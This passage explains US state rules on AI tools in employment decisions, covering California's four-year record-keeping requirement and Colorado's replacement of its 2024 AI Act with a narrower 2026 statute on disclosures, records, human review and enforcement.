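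Good testing isn't a complete defence either, because the employer still has to justify using a tool that has an adverse impact, as under Title VII. Employers must keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Those records could let a claimant's expert check the employer's tests or run new ones.

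Colorado, by contrast, has repealed its 2024 AI Act, which would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to complete impact assessments. Organisations that complied would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops both the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

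The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it. The law contains no general duty to test for bias. Developers must tell deployers about updates likely to have a material effect on a system's outputs or performance, and developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years. These records can include version numbers and change logs, which would help a tester identify which version was used for a disputed decision.

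The new law also gives people a right to human review of an adverse decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the relevant evidence and must "not default to the system output". Planting known errors in closed cases would be a good way to test that last condition, though the law does not require it.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and organisations usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. But people can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and complying with the new law is no defence. An employer could therefore send every notice, keep every record and still lose a case over a disparity it never tested for.
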